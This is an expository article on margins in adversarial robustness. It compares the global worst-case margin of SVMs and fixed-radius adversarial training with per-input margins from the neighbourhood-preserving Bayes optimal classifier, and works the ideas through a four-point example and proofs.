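# Large-margin classification and adversarial robustness: one worst-case margin or a margin at each input

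## What a margin is and how it relates to robustness

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. The margin at an input is the length of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about it. Large-margin classification means choosing, among the classifiers that fit the training data, one whose boundary is far from those data. Adversarial robustness means that the answer stays correct when somebody deliberately makes a small change to the input. Both ideas concern the distance from a point to the boundary, and for a single point they amount to the same thing. For a whole data set they can differ, because each input has its own margin and somebody has to decide which margins matter.

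The study of adversarial robustness took its present form when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that a network misclassifies after a change people can hardly see. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Finding it exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. One of their networks misclassified only 1.54% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits barely readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label.

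The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and a margin describes the worst direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after more than a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

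### Measuring the distance

A perturbation is a vector δ added to the input x, and a norm measures its length. Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ limit on an image allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than the limit.

A margin means very little without a stated norm, because the difference between norms is large in practice. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the usual benchmark radii for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A perturbation that moves every number by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. Conversely, a change of 0.5 to a single number stays within the ℓ2 radius but is about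 16 times the ℓ∞ radius.

For a linear classifier with two classes, which computes a score w·x + b and predicts by its sign, the margin at a correctly classified input has an exact formula. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it as

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where p is the norm on the perturbation. For ℓ2 perturbations the divisor is the Euclidean length of w. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum can be enormous. Take 3,072 weights, each +1 or −1, and an input with a score of 10. Its ℓ2 margin is about 0.18. Its ℓ∞ margin is about 0.0033, less than one brightness step out of 255. Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but an attacker can push all of them the harmful way together. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the fragility of neural networks mainly on this kind of linear behaviour,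 where earlier explanations had pointed to nonlinearity and overfitting.

Neither norm matches human perception well, and real attackers don't have to stay within limits set by either. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm limits a highly restricted model of the threat. But they defend using this model because it is precise enough to test, and because a system that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

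### Many margins, and two ways to sum them up

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write the margin at an input x with correct label y as

$$d(x, y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq y.$$

If the classifier gets x wrong, no change is needed, so the margin is zero. Some authors use a signed margin instead. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) give a misclassified input a negative margin whose size is its distance to the boundary.

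A data set of n inputs has n margins, which are commonly reduced to one number in two ways. The global margin is the smallest of them, and a hard-margin support vector machine, the classic large-margin method, makes it as large as possible. The average margin is their mean. Both depend on the sign convention. With unsigned margins, one mistake sets the global margin to zero. Wu and Yu also drop the sign when they take the average, so an input deep inside the wrong region counts as much in their average as one equally deep inside the right region. Below, a misclassified input contributes zero.

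### The logit margin is something else

A neural network computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. It is a difference between outputs, whereas the margin is a distance between inputs. The logit margin is a tempting substitute because it takes only one pass through the network to compute, but multiplying all the scores by ten makes it ten times larger without moving the boundary.

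For a linear classifier, dividing the logit margin by the size of the weights gives the margin. A deep network has no single divisor, because its scores change quickly in some places and slowly in others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger margin.

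The logit margin is often a reasonable substitute for the input-space margin. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated input-space margins for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, on a range of networks trained for robustness. For most of the networks, ranking images by logit margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by estimated input-space margin, with correlations of up to 0.86. The match was much worse for two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with methods designed to enlarge input-space margins, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues.

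### Robust accuracy is one point on a curve

The usual score for a robust classifier is its robust accuracy (astuteness, in some of the theoretical literature). Fix a robustness radius r. An input counts as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label under every perturbation of length up to r. This is the same as requiring its margin to exceed r. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the resulting score as

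$$\rho(r) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with margin greater than } r}{n}.$$

As the perturbation radius r grows from zero, robust accuracy starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises. It drops by 1/n each time r reaches the margin of another of the n inputs, so the curve of robust accuracy against r shows the whole distribution of margins. A benchmark that reports robust accuracy at 8/255 gives one point on that curve.

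If the classifier makes no mistakes, the global margin is the radius at which the curve first drops below 100%. The average margin is the area under the curve, since each of the n inputs adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to that input's margin. Two curves can have the same area under them, or first drop below 100% at the same radius, and still have quite different shapes.

An ordinary network can classify unperturbed inputs accurately and still have small margins. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, which means that every margin on that test set is 8/255 or less.

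### Training for a fixed radius

Adversarial training is the most common way to raise robust accuracy. It looks for network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big) \right],$$

where L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse, and the outer average runs over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack. Starting somewhere in the ball of radius r around an input, the algorithm takes a small step that raises the loss, returns to the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed inputs this search has found.

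If L counted errors, the bracket would be 1 for an input with a margin of r or less and 0 for any other, and the objective would equal one minus the robust accuracy at r. An input with a margin of 2r would count the same as one with a margin just above r. Real training uses a smooth loss, which makes the cut-off gradual, but the radius is still the same for every input. Someone has to choose that radius before training starts, and Ding and colleagues call the choice arbitrary.

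### What an attack can establish

Researchers usually cannot compute a deep network's margin exactly. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether any adversarial example exists within a given radius is NP-complete for networks that use ReLU, a common unit that replaces negative values with zero. No known algorithm solves every such problem in reasonable time, so researchers run attacks instead.

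If an attack finds a misclassified point at distance 0.03, the margin is at most 0.03, but the attack may have missed a closer one. An attack that finds no such point within the radius doesn't rule one out. Margins measured this way are therefore upper bounds on the true margins, and any robust accuracy computed from them is also an upper bound. *RobustBench* (2020) explains that certified methods give lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

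The size of the error is known only for networks small enough that the true minimum distance can be computed. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verification program to find this minimum for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. In the ℓ∞ cases where the program finished, a strong attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many individual cases the true distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's. Marro and Lombardi got closer by taking the shortest distance found by any of seven attacks, which overestimated the true distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average, again on small networks.

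For large networks, we have only consistency checks. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. These small differences are consistent with the identity between robust accuracy and the distribution of margins. But both figures come from attacks, so we can't use their agreement to determine how close either is to the true value.

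### Four inputs on a line

A small example shows what the summary numbers leave out. Four inputs lie on a line, with those at 0 and 20 negative and those at 2 and 10 positive. A classifier that gets all four right needs a boundary between 0 and 2 and another between 10 and 20. Both classifiers below put the lower boundary at 1 and differ only in the upper one.

| Input | Label | Margin, boundaries at 1 and 15 | Margin, boundaries at 1 and 11 |
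|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | positive | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | positive | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | negative | 5 | 9 |
| **Smallest** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 3 | 3 |

The global margin is 1 in both columns, and no classifier that labels all four inputs correctly can have a larger one, because 0 and 2 are only two units apart. The average margin is 3 in both columns. Moving the upper boundary towards 10 reduces the margin at 10 by the same amount as it increases the margin at 20, so the global margin and the average are the same for every boundary position from 11 to 19.

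Robust accuracy does separate the classifiers, but which one scores higher depends on the radius. At radius 3, the boundary at 15 protects two of the four inputs and the boundary at 11 protects one. At radius 7, the boundary at 15 protects none, while the boundary at 11 still protects the input at 20.

A single required radius also doesn't settle where the upper boundary should go. A classifier meets a radius at an input if it gives the correct label to every point strictly closer than that radius, so a boundary exactly at that distance is allowed. No classifier can meet radius 5 at both 0 and 2, because their labels differ and the point 1, which is within 5 of both, can have only one label. Both classifiers meet radius 1 at all four inputs. The close pair at 0 and 2 therefore limits the radius for the whole line to 1, which is too small to determine where the boundary should go in the wide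 gap between 10 and 20.

Someone who judges a classifier by its worst-case margin will accept either of these two, because both make the smallest margin as large as it can be. A support vector machine maximises this smallest margin, and a common radius for all inputs constrains it. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) puts the rival view in general form: the margin at each input should be as wide as the surrounding data allow. On this view, the upper boundary belongs at 15, halfway across the gap, however little room there is between 0 and 2.

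## The case for one margin for all inputs

For linear classifiers, a computer can make the smallest margin as large as possible and solve the problem exactly, using a method called the support vector machine. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, date the method to a 1992 paper by Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, with roots going back to 1963. Its original purpose was accuracy on new data. Its link to deliberate attacks is exact in part, but the rest is looser than people often assume.

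### The hard-margin problem

Take n training inputs x_i with labels y_i, each +1 or −1, and a linear classifier with the score w·x + b. Its boundary is the hyperplane where the score is zero. A step of Euclidean length t in the direction −w/‖w‖ lowers the score by t‖w‖, and no other step of that length lowers it by more. An input with a positive score s therefore reaches the boundary after a distance of s/‖w‖. With the label included, so that the formula covers both classes, the signed margin is

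$$\frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)}{\|w\|}.$$

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is, so we are free to choose the scale. Choose it so that the training input closest to the boundary has y_i(w·x_i + b) = 1. The global margin is then 1/‖w‖. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, gives the margin as 2/‖w‖ because he counts the empty band on both sides of the boundary. Either way, the largest global margin belongs to the smallest w:

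$$\min_{w,b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This is a quadratic programme, with a squared objective and linear constraints. Any local minimum is also the global minimum, and only one w attains it. The problem is called "hard-margin" because its constraints allow no exceptions. A solution therefore exists only if some hyperplane separates the two classes.

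If we keep only three of the four inputs on the line from the earlier example (0, which is negative, and 2 and 10, which are positive), the solution is w = 1 and b = −1. This puts the boundary at 1 and gives scores of −1, 1 and 9. The inputs at 0 and 2 meet their constraints with equality. Such inputs are the support vectors, and the optimal w is a weighted sum of them alone. We could move the input at 10 to 100, or delete it, without changing the classifier, but moving the input at 2 to 1 would halve the global margin.

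The maximum-margin linear classifier keeps the correct label for every training input under every perturbation shorter than 1/‖w‖, and no other linear classifier guarantees all of them a larger radius. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, call such a classifier maximally robust, a definition they take from the robust optimisation literature. They like it because the optimisation determines the radius, whereas adversarial training requires someone to choose the radius beforehand, which they regard as that method's main drawback.

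### What a large margin promises on new inputs

The classical argument for large margins concerns ordinary accuracy. Suppose that all inputs have length at most R, that the boundary passes through the origin, and that every one of the n training inputs has a margin of at least γ. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999, as Larsen and Schalburg (2025) recount in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, that with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training data,

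$$\text{error on new inputs} \;\le\; C\left(\frac{R^2 \ln^2 n}{\gamma^2 n} + \frac{\ln(e/p)}{n}\right),$$

where C is a constant. The number of features does not appear, so a wide margin can protect against overfitting even when the inputs have thousands of dimensions. Halving the margin costs roughly as much as throwing away three quarters of the data. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) improved the logarithmic factor and proved that the resulting hard-margin bound is tight.

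This is good evidence for large margins, but weaker evidence for focusing on the smallest one. Larsen and Schalburg's own theorem allows some training inputs to have margins below γ. It adds the share of such inputs to the bound, along with a term that shrinks as the share does. If five inputs out of 10,000 lie close to the boundary, their share adds only 0.0005. The hard-margin bound would have to use the smallest of those five margins as γ for the entire data set.

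Both bounds are about new inputs that nobody has perturbed. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, bound the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy. For a linear classifier, their method charges each training input max(0, 2 − m/r), where m is its signed margin and r the robustness radius. The charge is at least 1 whenever the margin is r or less, and it vanishes once the margin reaches 2r. So if the global margin on the training data is at least 2r, the charges are all zero. For ℓ2 perturbations, inputs of length at most 1 and a boundary through the origin, their theorem then gives

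$$\text{robust error at } r \;\le\; \frac{2}{r\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2n}}.$$

With 60,000 training inputs, a radius of 0.1 and p = 1%, the right-hand side is about 8.8%. A second version of the theorem gives a slightly looser bound that holds for a range of radii at once, so a user can choose the radius after training. The premise is hard to meet, however, because a linear classifier with a global margin of 0.2 on 60,000 inputs of length 1 would need unusually well-separated data.

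### The same distance in other norms

For perturbations measured in some other norm, the formula needs the dual norm,

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta,$$

which is the most that a perturbation of length 1 can change the score. A perturbation of length r can change it by r‖w‖_* and no more. The signed margin is therefore y(w·x + b)/‖w‖_*. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations this gives the divisors named earlier, the Euclidean length of w and the sum of its absolute weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the formula for every ℓp norm.

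An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a linear classifier gives every pixel the same positive weight a, the weights have an ℓ2 norm of 28a and a sum of 784a, so every ℓ∞ margin is 1/28 of the ℓ2 margin. An ℓ2 margin of 2.8, which seems large for pixel values between 0 and 1, is then an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.1. An attacker can reach the boundary by shifting every pixel by a tenth of the scale.

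A classifier that uses a single pixel has equal ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins, because only one of its weights is nonzero. If that margin is 0.5 at the same input, the classifier is five times as robust to ℓ∞ perturbations as the classifier with equal weights, but less than a fifth as robust to ℓ2 perturbations.

An ordinary support vector machine maximises the global margin only in the ℓ2 norm. Faghri and colleagues use an equivalence that holds for any norm. For separable data, the classifier with the largest global margin is the one with the smallest dual norm ‖w‖_* under the same constraints as before. Protecting against ℓ∞ attacks therefore means minimising the sum of the absolute weights, which generally gives a different classifier. Anyone who maximises one margin for all inputs must still choose a norm.

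### Regularisation as a shared budget

Bring back the fourth input, at 20 and labelled negative. No single threshold now separates the classes, and the hard-margin problem has no solution. The soft-margin machine replaces the constraints with the hinge loss. Writing [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, it solves

$$\min_{w,b} \; c\,\|w\| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,1 - y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)\,\big]_+ .$$

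The first term is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Most software uses the square of the norm, which gives the same classifiers if c is adjusted to match.

Xu and colleagues proved that this penalty has an exact meaning as protection against an attacker. If no hyperplane separates the training data, then

$$\min_{w,b} \; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_{i} \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\big]_+ \;=\; \min_{w,b} \; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i} \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big]_+ .$$

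Under the constraint on the left, the attacker may move the training inputs by a total of c, and may apply all of it to one input or spread it over many.

The proof starts from the fact that the data are not separable, so every linear classifier misclassifies at least one input, and that input's hinge loss is already positive. Using the whole perturbation budget c on that input raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖_*. Splitting the budget among several inputs can't raise the loss further, because perturbing an input by s adds at most s‖w‖_* to the total.

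On separable data, the penalty gives only an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. For example, take the three inputs at 0, 2 and 10, with w = 10 and b = −10. Their scores, signed so that positive means correctly classified, are 10, 10 and 90. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower one score by 5, which leaves it well above 1. The worst-case loss is therefore zero, but the penalised objective is 5.

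### A ball around every input

The usual threat model in adversarial robustness is different. It gives the attacker a ball of radius r around each input separately, with no shared total. For a linear classifier, the worst hinge loss in a ball has a closed form. The hinge loss grows as y(w·x + b) falls, so the attacker wants y w·δ to be as small as possible. Its minimum over the ball is −r‖w‖_*, which gives

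$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big[1 - y\,(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\big]_+ \;=\; \big[1 - y\,(w \cdot x + b) + r\,\|w\|_*\big]_+ .$$

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the perturbation that attains this maximum in any norm. The ℓ2 perturbation points straight at the boundary, and the ℓ∞ perturbation moves every feature with a nonzero weight by r in the harmful direction.

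In this formula the norm is inside the bracket, so it appears once for each input, and it costs nothing at an input whose score is high enough. In the shared-budget theorem it stands outside the sum and appears once for the whole data set. The four inputs on the line show the difference, with w = 1 and b = −1 held fixed:

| Input | Label | Hinge loss, no attack | Shared budget of 2, spent on the input at 20 | Radius 0.5 at each input | Radius 2 at each input |
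|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | positive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | negative | 20 | 22 | 20.5 | 22 |
| **Total** | | 20 | 22 | 21.5 | 26 |

An attack budget shared across all points is easy to confuse with a separate budget for each point. The introduction to Ginodi's thesis gives the attacker a shared budget, as the theorem does, but omits the condition that the data are not separable. The abstract describes the attacker as moving points within a ball of fixed radius. Xu and colleagues criticise separate balls as too conservative, because n balls of radius c allow a total movement of nc. This criticism is fair for measurement noise in a training set, which is unlikely to push every point in its worst direction at once. It is much weaker for deliberate attacks on a deployed classifier, because somebody who disguises one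 malicious file today is no less able to disguise another tomorrow. The exact theorem about regularisation therefore describes a different threat from the one in most work on adversarial robustness.

Putting a separate ball around each input can also change which classifier is best. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, under ℓ∞ attacks. Again, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights appears inside the loss for each input. When gradient descent minimizes this loss, the weights end up pointing in what they call the robust max-margin direction, which has the largest ℓ2 margin after every input is expanded into a cube of the attacker's radius.

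One of their data sets, small enough to work out by hand, has two inputs, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both positive, with a boundary through the origin and an attack radius of ¼. Without an attacker, the best direction is proportional to (2, 1), which points towards the nearer input. With the attacker, each input becomes a square, and the corners nearest the origin are (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The best direction is then (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. The attacker can reduce to zero the ¼ that this feature contributes at the first input, so any weight on it is wasted.

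Xu and colleagues use a ball around every input in one place, to explain why support vector machines generalise. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. For any distance c > 0, they can pair almost every test input with a training input of the same label within distance c, provided the sample is large enough. Protection within radius c around the training inputs then covers nearly all the test inputs. This elegant argument for a uniform radius only works as the sample size tends to infinity. The proof divides the input space into cells of side c/√d, where d is the number of features, and requires many more training inputs than cells. For MNIST-sized images with pixels between 0 and 1, c = 1 gives 28⁷⁸⁴ cells for each label.

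### Gaussian kernels

A support vector machine can draw curved boundaries by first sending each input x to a vector Φ(x) in a much larger feature space and finding the best hyperplane there. The algorithm needs only inner products between these vectors, and a kernel function supplies them. The Gaussian kernel of width σ is

$$k(x, x') = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

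The machine now maximises the smallest distance in feature space. An attacker perturbs the input itself, so we need to know how far Φ(x) moves when x moves by δ. Every Φ(x) has length 1, and therefore

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where the last step uses 1 − e^(−u) ≤ u. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the feature vector by at most ‖δ‖/σ. If the margin in feature space is γ, the attacker has to move the feature vector by at least γ, and so has to move the input by at least γσ. One number again protects every training input.

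The actual margins can be much larger than this guarantee, and they differ from input to input. On the four-point line, a hard-margin machine with a Gaussian kernel separates all the inputs. With σ = 2, the feature-space margin is about 0.376 at each input, which guarantees an input margin of 0.75. The boundaries fall almost exactly at 1 and 15, so the actual margins are 1, 1, 5 and 5.

With σ = 5, the guaranteed margin rises to about 0.97. It cannot exceed 1, half the distance between the closest pair of inputs with different labels. The lower boundary hardly moves, but the upper one shifts to about 13.2. This leaves margins of about 3.2 at the input at 10 and 6.8 at the input at 20, even though the input at 10 has the larger margin in feature space. The wider kernel gives a better guaranteed margin but places the upper boundary less evenly between these two inputs.

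In an appendix, Xu and colleagues go beyond the lower bound and state an equality, under which the feature-space margin would determine the input margin exactly. The case σ = 2 contradicts this, since four equal feature-space margins correspond to input margins of 1 and 5. The proof wrongly assumes that the images of inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space. They all lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the nearest point on the separating hyperplane is usually not the image of any input.

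### Early attacks on support vector machines

Security researchers were attacking support vector machines before adversarial examples in deep networks became well known. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes the two lines of research as independent and points to a 2007 workshop on machine learning for computer security. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the early attacks on trained classifiers covered only linear classifiers and those in which one of the two classes occupies a convex region.

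*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended such attacks to kernel machines and neural networks. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score while keeping the altered sample within a fixed distance of the original. The paper tested it on a detector of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a set number.

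The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords was then enough to evade the linear support vector machine almost every time, regardless of the strength of the regularisation. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was harder to evade. Knowing the detector's inner workings gave the attacker only a small advantage, since attacks built on a substitute classifier trained on just 100 samples succeeded almost as often.

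Dual norms may explain part of the linear machine's weakness. An attacker with a fixed number of additions does best by repeatedly adding the keyword with the most helpful weight, up to its limit, and the attack did this. The relevant defence is to keep the largest single weight small, but the ℓ2 penalty limits that weight only loosely, by controlling the overall length of w.

Neural networks at first looked far more robust than either machine because the attack was weak. Their scores were nearly flat over large regions, where the attack stalled because it had no gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards typical harmless ones, and many of the stalled attacks then succeeded.

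### The attacker's budget

In these experiments the same limit applied to every file. Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort, which is the best reason for a single radius. Adding ten keywords takes about the same effort in one file as in another. An attacker who can alter every pixel of a photograph by 8/255 can do so whatever the photograph shows and however close it lies to the boundary. If we required less protection at the inputs that are hard to protect, the attacker would have no reason to make smaller changes there. Bertolace and colleagues describe using a ball of the same radius around every input as a common modelling assumption.

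A second argument, for the global margin itself, is that the attacker can often choose which input to perturb and needs to succeed only once. Someone with a thousand malicious files will send the one that takes the least work to disguise. The change they need to make is only as large as the smallest margin among those files, so a large average margin doesn't stop them if one file is close to the boundary.

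The practical argument for a single margin is that it makes classifiers easier to compare. Researchers usually judge defences by robust accuracy at fixed radii, as Faghri and colleagues note, so every classifier faces the same task. A separate radius for each input would most likely depend on an estimate of the distance to the other class. Laboratories with different data or different estimates would then test against different requirements, and a developer who chose the estimate could make the test easier. A single radius can also go into a specification before anyone has trained a classifier.

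These arguments support different targets for the margin. The budget argument supports a radius fixed in advance. If the attacker has that full budget, raising an input's margin from a third of it to two thirds still leaves that input open to attack. The argument from the attacker's choice of input supports making the smallest margin as large as possible, whatever the budget is. The difference doesn't matter when the smallest margin exceeds the budget, because every input is then safe.

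The two views disagree when the data rule out a margin as large as the attacker's budget. On the four-point line, an attacker with a budget of 5 can move the negative input at 0 past the positive input at 2 and on to 4. The budget correctly describes what the attacker can do, but it doesn't determine whether "negative" is still the right answer at 4.

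## The case for a margin fitted to each input

On the four-point line, the input closest to 4 is the positive one at 2. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider that enough reason to label 4 positive, even if an attacker produced it by moving the negative input at 0. They want the data to determine how much protection each input gets. They argue that a radius chosen in advance either forces errors on close pairs such as 0 and 2 or, if it is small enough to avoid those errors, gives inputs with more space around them less protection than they could have.

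They contrast their objective with that of the support vector machine, which they say "minimizes the worst-case margin over the training data". The support vector machine actually maximises that margin, but the contrast still holds. They want a large enough margin at every input, which a large global margin doesn't provide.

### Labels for inputs that never occur

The proposal starts from the distribution that generates the data. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts positive where η(x), the probability that an input x has a positive label, is at least ½, and negative elsewhere. No classifier is more accurate, but accuracy depends only on predictions on the support of the distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur. An attacker can push an input off the support, where the Bayes optimal rule is undefined. Two classifiers can therefore agree on the support, and so be equally accurate,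 but have very different margins.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri fill the empty space by copying the label from the nearest part of the support. Let μ⁺ be the part where positive is the better guess and μ⁻ the part where negative is. With ρ for distance in any chosen metric, their classifier is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho(x, \mu^+) \le \rho(x, \mu^-), \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

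They call it the neighbourhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. If the four inputs on the line are the only ones that can occur and their labels are certain, the classifier's boundaries are at 1 and 15, halfway across each gap between the classes.

Each input also gets its own robustness region. For an input x in μ⁺, the region is

$$V_x = \{x' : \rho(x, x') < \rho(x',\, \mu^- \cup \mu^{1/2})\},$$

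where μ^{1/2} contains the inputs whose label is a coin toss. In words, V_x holds the points closer to x than to anything outside x's own class. Negative inputs get the mirror image of this definition, and for a coin-toss input the region is just the input itself.

A point is closer to the input at 2 than to 0 if it lies above 1, and closer to 2 than to 20 if it lies below 11, so the region for 2 is (1, 11). The same comparison gives (5, 15) for the input at 10. The region around 2 gives one unit of protection on the left and nine on the right, so no ball centred on 2 could describe it. It also contains the input at 10, which is harmless because the two inputs have the same label.

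Every V_x contains a ball centered at x whose radius is half the distance from x to the other class, where the other class includes coin-toss inputs. If x′ is less than half that distance from x, then by the triangle inequality it is more than half that distance from the other class. The classifier's margin at an input it labels correctly is therefore at least half the input's distance to the other class. On the four-point line, the margins equal half that distance.

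### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem is that this protection does not reduce accuracy. Even if an input counts as a success only when the classifier labels all of V_x correctly, the share of successes equals the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier. This is because every point of V_x is closer to x than to the other class, so the classifier gives it the same label as x. If the classifier labels x correctly, it therefore labels all of V_x correctly.

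The second theorem states that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on regions that strictly contain V_x at every x. As worded, this is false. In one counterexample, the positive inputs are at (0, 1) and (10, 1), the negative inputs are at (0, −1) and (10, −1), and the classifier g labels the upper half-plane positive and the lower half-plane negative. The region V_x for (0, 1) leaves out (10, ½), which is closer to the negative input at (10, −1) than to (0, 1). By symmetry, each of the four regions is strictly contained in a half-plane on which g is constant. The proof assumes that any larger region must overlap the region of an input with the other label, but the added points may all lie in the regions of inputs with the same label.

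The argument needs a slightly different claim, which is true: a classifier must agree with g everywhere except at ties if it is as accurate as the Bayes optimal one and keeps the right label throughout every V_x. This is because any point closer to one class than to everything else in the support lies in some V_x, which fixes its label.

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, proved a result of this kind for a finite training set. They confine the attacker to the Voronoi cell of each training input, the set of points closer to it than to any other training input. For neighbouring training inputs at 2 and 10 on a line, the cells meet at 6. Against this attacker, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input, is the only one robust on every cell, again apart from ties. The theorem covers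 only the training inputs. They also observe that a small enough ball around a training input lies within its cell, so defences trained with small radii in effect learn to agree locally with the nearest-neighbour classifier.

Another accurate classifier can still do better at some inputs. On the line, moving the upper boundary from 15 towards 10 increases the margin at 20 but reduces it at 10. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore call their classifier a local maximum of robustness among classifiers with the best possible accuracy.

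Placing the boundary midway across every gap between the classes makes sense if attacks in the two directions are equally worrying. They weren't in the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, because attackers disguise malicious files as harmless and hardly anybody has a reason to do the opposite. A defender might then want the boundary much closer to the harmless files, if the resulting false alarms are tolerable.

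### Learning the regions from samples

In practice nobody knows the support, so an algorithm has to approach g by learning from samples. With finite data it cannot be right all the way up to the boundary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore shrink the regions by a factor κ between 0 and 1:

$$V_x^{\kappa} = \{x' : \rho(x, x') < \kappa\, \rho(x',\, \mu^- \cup \mu^{1/2})\}.$$

An algorithm is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every κ below 1, its robust accuracy on these regions converges in probability to the Bayes optimal accuracy as the training sample grows.

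| Input | Label | Full region | Region with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | everything below 1 | (−2, 0.67) |
| 2 | positive | (1, 11) | (1.33, 4) |
| 10 | positive | (5, 15) | (6.67, 13.33) |
| 20 | negative | everything above 15 | (16.67, 30) |

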